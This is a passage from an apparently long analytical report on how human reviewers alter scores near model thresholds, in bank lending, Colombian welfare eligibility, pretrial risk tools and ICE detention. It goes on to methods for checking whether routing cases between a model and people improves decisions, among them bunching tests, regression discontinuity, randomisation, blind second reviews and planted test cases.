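| Average attempts when the first rating just passed | 2.09 | 1.93 |
| Average attempts when the first rating just failed | 3.23 | 2.76 |
| Defaults within a year among loans that just passed, one or two attempts | 7.1% | 7.8% |
| Defaults within a year among loans that just passed, three or more attempts | 12.2% | 10.1% |

When the cut-off moved, the extra attempts moved with it. Loans that had taken three or more attempts also defaulted more often than others with the same final rating, but the difference was significant only at the cut-off. An applicant's first rating helped to predict default, but the change between the first and last ratings didn't, so on average the changes don't seem to have made the ratings more accurate.

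Some of the changes were probably honest. An officer who rechecks only rejected applications will correct mistakes that hurt applicants but miss those that helped them, which raises ratings. But loans defaulted more often when officers had spent less time on each attempt or had reduced the applicant's recorded debts and costs, which are easier to leave out than income is to invent. Careful correction doesn't explain either pattern very well.

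### How a pile-up reveals altered scores

The bank archived every attempt, which its loan officers generally didn't know. Most organisations keep only the final version of a record, but they can still detect altered scores by looking for bunching, an unusual concentration of cases on one side of a threshold.

Suppose families qualify for a benefit with a poverty score of 47 or less, and about 2,000 families would honestly get each score from 44 to 50. The test works as follows:

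1. Count the families at each score.
2. Use the counts further from the threshold to estimate how many families should be just below and just above it. Families who score 47 and 48 live in much the same way, so the two counts should be similar.
3. Compare the estimates with the actual counts. If 2,500 families score 47 and only 1,500 score 48, someone has probably moved about 500 of them across.
4. Look for the same pattern where nobody had a reason to alter scores, such as in an anonymous survey or in data from before staff knew the formula. If it appears there too, manipulation is probably not the cause.

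Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, applied this reasoning to Colombia, where a score of 47 or less entitled urban families to subsidised health insurance. Municipal officials organised the interviews and processed the answers. Some time after July 1997, the central government gave them the scoring formula. From 1998, far fewer people scored just above 47 than at or just below it, and the gap grew over the following years. Scores calculated from separate household surveys, which didn't affect anyone's benefits, showed no such gap.

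Camacho and Conover also looked for families with almost exactly the same answers as others interviewed in the same municipality and month. They identified about 415,000 people in places where this was unusually common. Of these, 97% scored below the threshold of 47, compared with 50% of people in a 1993 national survey. The comparison isn't perfect, because poor families in similar housing may give similar answers. But that can't explain why one municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods in a single day and gave them all a score of 31.

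The bunching test detects scores that someone moved just far enough to cross the threshold, but it can miss scores moved further. Those 45,000 people had a score of 31, well below the threshold of 47, so they added nothing to the pile-up there.

Recalculating the scores wouldn't have caught most of the manipulation either, because most of the false scores came from false answers. When Camacho and Conover put the recorded answers through the formula, they usually got the recorded score, and the drop above 47 was still there.

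An organisation should check both edges of an uncertainty band for bunching. Cases are likely to cluster just outside the band if the staff who enter the data want to avoid a review, and just inside it if they want a person to decide. Bunching also undermines research that compares cases on either side of a threshold, as Haim and Vaithianathan did with risk categories in child protection, because such comparisons assume that nobody chose which side a case fell on.

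### Defendants "on the cusp"

In *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) found people adjusting answers in American courts, where pretrial officers use a risk tool to recommend whether to release a defendant before trial. She interviewed 74 people involved in this work, 48 of them in Virginia, and observed officers in eight places.

Virginia's score depends partly on whether the defendant has a job and whether they have a history of drug abuse. When a defendant was close to the line between the two recommendations, one officer said, "I will go back and play with it and change it". Changing an answer usually made no difference to the recommendation. When it did, he sometimes kept the new answer, if he thought it was legitimate.

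It is hard to say where interpretation ends and rule-bending begins. One officer counted a defendant as employed if they worked 20 hours a week, including informal work, while another in the same agency required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. Both might have been sincere, but a defendant who worked 25 hours a week could get a different score depending on who did the interview.

Virginia's officers can also override the tool openly, but state guidelines limit this to 15% of recommendations. Some get around the limit by leaving the recommendation alone and describing "aggravating" or "mitigating" circumstances in a note to the court. A low official override rate could therefore hide much disagreement. Riley found that staff in places with no formal override policy influenced the judge in other ways. So banning overrides, as the bank did, or limiting them may lead staff to exercise some of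 their discretion in ways that are harder to monitor.

### Assessments completed after the decision

Direct evidence that people write justifications after deciding is scarce, because a form completed to fit a decision looks much like one completed before it. The closest documented case concerns US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Its Risk Classification Assessment recommends whether ICE should detain the people it arrests or release them while their immigration cases proceed.

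The inspector general of ICE's parent department examined the tool in *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (DHS OIG, 2015). Officers had to go through as many as 178 questions, which added 15 to 30 minutes to each interview. With two levels of review, the assessment could add several hours to intake. ICE therefore let busy offices postpone it for up to five days. Officers there assessed people informally on arrival and completed the formal assessment later.

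ICE allowed the delay, so it wasn't rule-bending in itself. But because of the delay, officers had already formed a view when they answered the formal questions, and they could easily have chosen answers that supported it. The inspector general didn't report whether any did.

A later audit found that officers often failed to record adequate reasons for overriding the tool. According to HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*, ICE released 11,754 people against the tool's advice in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years. Auditors sampled 266 of these cases and found insufficient justification in 190 (71%). As when officers invent reasons afterwards, a later reader can't find out why the officer made the decision.

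### Defendants who never get a score

Staff can also avoid a tool by not running it. Virginia's assessment requires an interview, which usually takes place in jail, and jail staff have to bring the defendant to the pretrial officer. Pretrial officers told Riley they suspected that some jail staff, to save themselves the trouble, falsely reported that defendants had declined the interview. One manager raised the problem with the sheriff but concluded that little could be done. Riley didn't observe a false report herself.

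A public defender said that the court holds it against defendants when they have no score and a note says they didn't cooperate. In Allegheny, by contrast, screeners handled referrals without a score in the old way. An organisation that routes cases by score needs a rule for unscored ones, and it shouldn't assume that the person is responsible for the missing score.

Kentucky avoids this problem because its tool needs no interview and state-run call centres calculate the scores. Its pretrial officers still write reports that can persuade a judge to depart from the recommendation. Police officers have resisted technology more directly. Riley cites research by Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin on officers who ignored predictions of crime "hot spots" or interfered with patrol-car antennae so that managers couldn't listen to them.

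### A detention tool that came to match its officers

ICE's tool rates a person's risk of absconding and their danger to the public as low, medium or high. It could originally recommend release, detention with the option of paying a bond, or detention without bond. For some combinations of ratings it made no recommendation and left the decision to a supervisor, which is equivalent to an uncertainty band. Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing with Impunity*, analysed 454,891 decisions from 2012 to 2016 and found that the tool had made no recommendation in about 22% of them.

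That share hardly changed, but the kinds of cases in it did. Until January 2014, the tool recommended detention with bond for someone with a high risk of absconding and a low danger rating. After that, it left the decision to a supervisor. It also left cases with a medium rating for both risks to a supervisor until February 2015, when it began recommending detention without bond. ICE had redefined which cases were borderline, although nobody had shown that the risks themselves had changed.

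One reason for the changes was that officers disagreed with the tool. According to a January 2014 memo, ICE was revising the scoring partly to match "the actual Detain/Release decisions currently being generated" by its officers, so that supervisors would need to override the tool less often. In its response to DHS OIG, ICE reported that overrides had fallen from 21.9% of recommendations to 7.6% and presented this as an improvement. The inspector general replied that this measured only whether the recommendations matched what officers would have done anyway.

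The 2014 changes made the tool more severe towards people with criminal records and more lenient towards some people without them. Political priorities mattered too, and the 2015 changes closely followed the Obama administration's new list of whom to deport first.

Koulish and Evans find the clearest sign of officers' influence in 2017. Supervisors' override rate for people with a low danger rating rose from about 15% in February to almost 40% in May. In June, ICE stopped the tool from recommending release for anyone, and overrides quickly fell. Koulish and Evans conclude that the officers had in effect trained the tool. That may be partly right, but the Trump administration had taken office in January and begun arresting and detaining people regardless of risk. The new policy could have caused both the rise in overrides and the change to the tool.

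Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that the June 2017 change also cut releases by about half, from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Some officers must have been releasing people because the tool recommended it, or because its recommendation made release easier to defend. Removing one of the tool's options should have had little effect if the tool had only reflected decisions officers were already making. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone against the tool's recommendation. An agency that adjusts a tool to suit its most insistent staff can therefore change how other staff decide.

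### Pay, votes, blame and sympathy

The motive is clearest at the bank. Loan officers made more attempts on larger loans, which paid them more, and after a few months of poor results. Berg, Puri and Rocholl found in a later version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), that low performers manipulated more towards the end of the year. They estimate that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

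In Colombia the motive seems to have been votes. The pile-up was larger in municipalities with closer mayoral elections, where each vote was worth more. Some of the families who gained were still poor by most standards. People who scored exactly 47 in the 1993 survey had an average income of about $49 a month each, adjusted for purchasing power, and those just above the threshold were probably only a little better off. But Camacho and Conover point out that the manipulation took resources from the people the programme was meant to reach first.

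Virginia's pretrial officers had more varied motives. The officer who accepted informal work thought the question was about whether a defendant's time had some structure, which is a sensible reading of a crude rule. Others were protecting themselves. One recommended against release in child sex cases because of the "optics", and another would rather have the judge overrule him than be blamed for a later crime. Several officers wanted drug users in jail for the users' own safety, even when the tool recommended release. Concern for defendants can therefore lead officers to bend the rules towards either release or detention.

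Prejudice is harder to establish from records like these. Koulish and Evans attribute ICE's decisions to a punitive and racially biased culture, and cite other research and lawsuits as evidence. Their own data show that officers detained many people whom the tool rated low-risk. The law required some of those detentions, and the data can't show why officers chose the rest.

### What a retrained model learns from altered records

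Organisations usually retrain a model on records that the model and their staff have produced. None of these researchers retrained a model on altered records and measured the damage, but their findings suggest what would happen.

The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt, so the applicant with debts of €23,000 or €19,000 would appear in the training data with debts of €10,000. If a third of the loans rated 11 took three or more attempts, the whole group would have a default rate of about 8.6%, compared with 7.8% for loans that took one or two. A retrained model would overestimate the risk of €10,000 of debt and give worse ratings to people who truly owed that much. It would probably also rely more on facts that officers can't alter, such as the applicant's age or how they use an existing account.

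Training on the first rating instead would help at this bank, since that rating was the informative one. The benefit might not last, because officers who knew the bank was using their first entries could decide on convenient figures before typing anything.

Well-meant changes can do as much damage as selfish ones. The damage depends on whether the new value predicts the outcome better than the old one. If defendants with odd jobs turn up to court as reliably as those with regular jobs, recording them as employed does a retrained model little harm and may improve it. If they turn up less often, the model will learn to give employment less weight, and defendants with regular jobs will get less credit than they deserve.

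When staff complete an assessment after deciding a case, their answers may partly reflect the decision. A model trained to predict decisions from those answers will look very accurate in tests but do worse on new cases, where nobody has decided yet. If jail staff prevent some interviews, the model will have no data on those defendants, who may differ from the rest.

*How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* suggests how far structured records can drift from what staff know. The study used data on 2,000 child protection cases in Washington state, where caseworkers filled in a risk assessment and also wrote notes about each family. Other researchers had already converted the notes into numerical codes. Among cases where the notes described a risk, the share in which the assessment recorded "no risk" on the same point was:

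| Risk described in the notes | Assessment recorded "no risk" |
|---|---|
| Unsafe home | 31.5% |
| Economic hardship | 27.2% |
| Medical evidence of sexual abuse | 25.0% |
| Lack of basic resources | 22.6% |
| Medical evidence of physical injury | 9.5% |

Mismatches also occurred in the other direction. In 45% of the cases where the notes indicated that a child could protect themselves, the assessment recorded at least a moderate risk that they couldn't.

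These figures don't prove that caseworkers bent the rules, because the caseworker may have written the notes at a different time, or the form may have defined the risk differently. A child might have suffered abuse but no longer be in danger because a parent had stepped in. Whatever the reason, a model trained only on the assessments would treat many homes as examples of safe ones even though caseworkers had described them as unsafe. More than 30 states have adopted this assessment, and developers have since built parts of it into newer algorithms.

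The assessments also contained caseworkers' opinions of the parents, and one of these, how well a parent cooperated with the agency, was among the strongest predictors of the overall risk rating. Each one-point increase in the risk score for cooperation raised the odds of a high overall rating by about 52%. A parent who got on badly with one caseworker could therefore appear in the training data as a greater danger to their child.

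Retraining a model to match staff decisions would do automatically what ICE did by hand in 2014. Overrides would fall, and the model would seem to be improving even if it were only copying its reviewers' mistakes. Outcome data can't reveal unnecessary detentions, because people in detention have no opportunity to abscond. Releases could have provided some evidence, but DHS OIG found that ICE didn't track how many of the people the tool recommended for release later absconded.

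## How to measure whether a routing scheme in use improves decisions

A fall in overrides, like the one ICE reported, doesn't show that decisions have improved. Comparing reviewers' error rate on routed cases with the model's error rate on the rest can be just as misleading. In the earlier invented example, reviewers are wrong on 25% of the 2,000 routed cases and the model is wrong on 5% of the rest, yet routing avoids 200 errors because the model would have been wrong on 35% of the routed cases. Managers need the answers the model would have given on routed cases to know this, and systems often don't store them.

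### Outcomes that appear for only one choice

Even with both answers on file, someone has to find out which was right, and a child protection office may never learn this about the reports it closes. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on diagnosing heart conditions, links it to a problem medical researchers described in 1983. Estimates of how accurate a diagnosis is can be wrong if only some patients get the definitive test.

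Suppose reviewers investigate 800 of the 2,000 reports in the band and find neglect in 500. The model would have investigated 700, including 400 of the same ones. Reports on which they agree don't affect the comparison, whatever the truth about them. That leaves 700 disagreements:

| | Reports | Neglect | Errors avoided by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only reviewers chose to investigate | 400 | 250 | 100 |
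| Only the model would have investigated | 300 | Unknown | Between −300 and 300 |

Routing might therefore have done anything from avoiding 400 errors to adding 200. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops ways to narrow such ranges with explicit assumptions instead of guessing the missing outcomes. For example, 62.5% of the reports that both the reviewers and the model flagged for investigation involved neglect. If the share is no higher among the 300 reports that reviewers closed against the model's recommendation, routing avoided at least 25 errors.

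Assuming that the two shares are equal is risky, because reviewers may have had good reasons to close those reports. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that missing outcomes are a bigger problem when the decision-maker has information that the algorithm lacks. Those are also the cases where routing is most likely to help.

Missing outcomes also affect model training. In simulations of a child maltreatment hotline, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) found that models trained on outcomes did worse when outcomes were available only for reports that people had screened in.

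### Comparing people and the model on the same cases

Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, analyse deferral as if it were a medical treatment. The treatment is having a person decide instead of the model, and the outcome is whether the decision is right. Their method requires knowing the right answer for every case in the evaluation.

If the model's answers to the deferred cases are available, each case can be scored 1 if only the person was right, −1 if only the model was right, and 0 otherwise. The effect of deferral is the average score over all deferred cases. In the worked example, people are right on 75% of cases in the band and the model on 65%, so the effect is 10 percentage points.

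In this example, the whole system's accuracy rises by only 2 points, from 89% to 91%, because a fifth of the cases go to people. Dividing 2 points by one fifth gives the same 10-point gain on the deferred cases, so an auditor can calculate this gain from the overall figures without seeing the model's answer to each deferred case.

An organisation can usually run the model in the background on deferred cases and record its answers, which costs very little and does not affect the people concerned. It should also record whether the reviewer saw each answer. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, recommends collecting both the algorithm's outputs and descriptions of how advisers used them.

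### Cases just inside and just outside the band

When the model's answers to deferred cases aren't available, for example because the system's owner won't share them with an outside auditor, Palomba and colleagues use a regression discontinuity. Cases just inside the edge of the band should be very similar to cases just outside it, except that people decide the ones inside. So a sudden change in accuracy at the edge is probably due to the change of decision-maker.

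Suppose an office defers a case when the model's estimated chance of being wrong is at least 30%, and the results near that edge are as follows:

| Estimated chance that the model is wrong | Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 24–26% | Model | 75% |
| 26–28% | Model | 73% |
| 28–30% | Model | 71% |
| 30–32% | Person | 76% |
| 32–34% | Person | 75% |
| 34–36% | Person | 74% |

The office can estimate the effect in three steps:

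1. Draw a line through the model's results and extend it to the edge, where it reaches 70%.
2. Do the same for people's results, which gives 76.5%.
3. Subtract one from the other, which gives an effect of 6.5 points.

Comparing only the two nearest rows would give 5 points, which is too low because the cases just inside the edge are slightly harder.

If one error is as bad as 20 reviews, as assumed earlier, a review is worthwhile when it improves accuracy by more than 5 points. This office should therefore consider widening its band a little. But even with 500 cases in each row, the margin of error would be about 6.6 points, so 3,000 decisions wouldn't quite rule out an effect of zero.

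The estimate applies only to cases at the edge of the band. In the middle, people might be 20 points better than the model or no better at all. The method also assumes that deferring one case doesn't affect decisions on the others. If extra cases tire reviewers, the estimate will overstate the benefit of widening the band.

The comparison isn't sound if staff alter scores to move cases across the edge, and bunching is one warning sign. An evaluator can also look for jumps in outcomes at a false edge, where the decision-maker doesn't change, or for jumps at the real edge in facts that the decision couldn't have affected, such as the child's age. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2021) reviews checks of this kind. Failing one is a good reason to distrust the comparison, though passing them all doesn't prove that it is sound.

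### Results on photographs, galaxies, hate speech and X-rays

Palomba and colleagues tried both methods on four real datasets, using stored human answers and seven deferral systems. When the best systems deferred the 10% of cases that seemed most suitable for people, people were over 25 percentage points more accurate than the model on everyday photographs and on possible hate speech. When people took every case, they were only 2 or 3 points more accurate. On chest X-rays, their largest advantage was 21 points, with 20% of the images deferred.

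Galaxy pictures were an exception. People did worse than the model when the system deferred more than 30% of the pictures and had no statistically significant advantage when it deferred fewer.

On the X-rays, deferral improved accuracy for men by up to 26 points, while the improvement for women was smaller and not statistically significant. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral benefited men but not women. That conclusion seems too strong, because people decided only about 180 test images when 20% were deferred, and a real benefit for women could easily go undetected in so few images.

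The comparison at the edge was much less informative. Most of its estimates on real data weren't significant, partly because the test sets were small and partly because people and the model were often about equally good at the edge. The clearest positive result was a 35-point advantage for people on hate speech when 10% of cases were deferred. The estimates for the galaxy data are unreliable because the method found jumps at false edges and the scores clustered around one value.

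As in the earlier tests on stored answers, no reviewer received a routed case.

### Randomising who decides

An office could randomly assign some cases in the band to people or to the model. This would measure the effect across the whole band without relying on similar cases at its edge. It would also address the problem of missing outcomes, by an argument that *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) develops for bail decisions.

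Suppose we randomly assign 1,000 reports to reviewers and another 1,000 to the model. Nobody knows how many reports in each group involve neglect, but random assignment makes that number, N, about the same in both.

- Reviewers investigate 400 reports and find neglect in 250. They have made 150 needless investigations and missed N − 250 cases, so they have made N − 100 errors.
- The model investigates 350 reports, and 175 involve neglect. It has made 175 needless investigations and missed N − 175 cases, so it has made N errors.

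Reviewers therefore made 100 fewer errors, whatever N is. This assumes that investigations reliably detect neglect and that families don't behave differently because a model decided their case.

Ben-Michael and colleagues randomised whether a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw a risk tool's recommendation before deciding on bail. The judge made every decision. Those decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of the 943 cases where it was hidden and 75.5% of the 948 where it was visible. So the tool had some influence, but the judge's error rate didn't improve. The tool alone would have done worse, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

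The main drawback of randomising is that some cases go to the worse decision-maker. In the worked example, giving the model 1,000 band cases adds 100 errors. An office can reduce the number of added errors by randomising only a strip of scores around the edge. Kluger and Owen (2021) call this a tie-breaker design in *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs*. They calculate that a regression discontinuity needs about 2.8 times as many cases as a tie-breaker design to measure the effect at a single score equally well.

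Randomising a wider strip gives a more precise answer but loses more of the benefit of normal routing. In a simple model from *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (2018), as summarised by Kluger and Owen, randomising the middle half of all cases loses a quarter as much of that benefit as randomising everything. It is as informative as a regression discontinuity design with 2.3 times as many cases, while full randomisation is as informative as one with four times as many.

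It would be unethical to let a model close reports of serious abuse or detain people just to see how often it was wrong, and in Europe it might also be illegal. In such settings, a safer option is to send human reviewers a random sample of the cases that the model would normally decide. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes random manual checks of benefit claims where the system predicts no change in what the claimant receives.

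Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to flag possible fraud in requests for advance benefit payments. It sends staff a mix of flagged and randomly chosen requests without showing them a risk score or telling them that a model made the referral, which is a sensible way to prevent them from copying the model's judgement. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the model is about three times as effective at finding fraud as random selection. But DWP counts a referral as correct if the staff member refuses the payment, so wrongly refusing a legitimate claimant flagged by the model counts as a success for the model.

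### Blind second reviews

An office can also give a routed case to a second reviewer who doesn't know what the first reviewer or the model decided. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) describes this approach for an AI system that assesses how urgently patients monitored at home need attention. No test can establish the correct urgency, so the researchers first measured how often clinicians disagreed with one another. They then compared each clinician and the AI with a separate standard that excluded that participant's own ratings. Independent clinicians examined the cases that the AI had rated much more urgent than most reviewers had.

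The main drawback is time. At Allegheny's 30 to 60 minutes per referral, 200 second reviews would take 100 to 200 hours. Agreement between reviewers also doesn't prove accuracy, because two people who read the same incomplete file can make the same mistake. Second reviews raise few ethical objections as long as the office acts on what it finds. If the second reviewer thinks a child is in danger, the office can't wait until the evaluation ends.

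### Planted cases with known answers

Airports have long planted test cases for their screeners. Their X-ray systems occasionally insert a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the picture of a passenger's bag and record whether the screener notices. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners. The results predicted how well screeners detected real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle past them.

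It took about 100 tests per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. For decisions about someone's job, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, which by their formula would take about 170 tests.

Few offices could manage that. If an office with 2,000 band cases a year added tests at the airport's rate of about 3%, it would have roughly 60 a year for its whole staff. If reviewers got a quarter of them wrong, the margin of error on the office's error rate would be about 11 percentage points. Sixty tests would be enough to detect widespread rubber-stamping, but not to rank individual reviewers.

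Planted cases also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that about one planted image in six looked artificial because the item didn't line up with the rest of the bag. This made the threats slightly easier to spot. They estimate that screeners would have missed 12.8% of the threats without the misalignment, instead of 11.7%. A welfare claim is probably harder to fake, because a reviewer may telephone the claimant. Old cases with known outcomes would look more realistic, as long as staff don't recognise them.

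It would be unethical to plant a case that delayed an emergency or led staff to contact a real family about an invented allegation. Staff should also know that some cases are tests, as airport screeners do.

### Randomising the width of the band

Randomising individual cases can't show how a wider band would affect reviewers, because the same people handle cases from both groups. In the bail trial, the judge saw the tool's output only in even-numbered cases. Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that a judge who sees a score only some of the time might ignore it to stay consistent, but follow it if it appeared every time. They also model reviewers who respond less as they see more high-risk warnings or see the tool make mistakes.

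An organisation with many offices could instead choose at random which ones use a wider band. The comparison would include the effects of workload and habit. In the earlier example with tired reviewers, the wider band added 60 errors per 10,000 cases. If error rates typically vary by about two percentage points between offices for other reasons, the organisation would need roughly 175 offices at each width to detect that difference reliably.

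Having each office try both widths in random order would reduce this number, but reviewers might carry habits from one period to the next. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes in behaviour. They propose giving some people the algorithm throughout, others not at all, and the rest for periods that start or end at different times. Researchers can then compare new users with experienced ones to see the effect of habit, and compare people who have just lost the algorithm with people who never had it to see whether using it changed their unaided skill.

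Varying the band also means similar families get different treatment depending on where they live. This is hard to justify unless the organisation is unsure which width is better and would be willing to use either everywhere.

### What to measure first

Suppose the reviewers in the worked example can see the model's answers and copy them on some cases, whether or not they are right. The number of errors that routing avoids is then:

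errors avoided = n × (1 − c) × (m − r)

Here n is the number of routed cases and c is the share on which reviewers copy the model. The model's error rate on routed cases is m, and r is the reviewers' error rate when they decide for themselves. With n = 2,000 and m = 35%, the results are:

| | Share copied | Reviewers' own error rate | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0% | 25% | 200 |
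| With copying | 60% | 25% | 80 |
| With a heavier load | 0% | 33% | 40 |
| With both | 60% | 33% | 16 |

In the last row, 2,000 reviews at 30 to 60 minutes each would take about 60 to 125 hours for every error avoided.

An organisation should first measure m − r, the gap between the model's error rate and the reviewers' own error rate on the same routed cases. Discouraging copying won't help if the gap is zero, and will do harm if the reviewers are worse than the model. In the last row, lowering the reviewers' own error rate by one point would avoid eight more errors, whereas lowering the share copied by one point would avoid only 0.4.

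To measure the gap, the organisation can take a random sample of routed cases, store the model's answers and hide them from reviewers. It also needs the best available evidence of the right answers, such as later outcomes or a panel's judgement. Reviewers should review these cases as part of their normal workload.

If people's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, a sample of 400 cases would measure a 10-point gap to within about 6 points. Distinguishing a 2-point gap from zero would take over 4,000 cases, more than twice as many as the office routes in this example.

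The organisation can then measure how often reviewers copy the model by showing them its answers on another random sample. If reviewers beat the model by 10 points when its answers are hidden but by only 4 when the answers are visible, the formula implies that they copy it in about 60% of cases.
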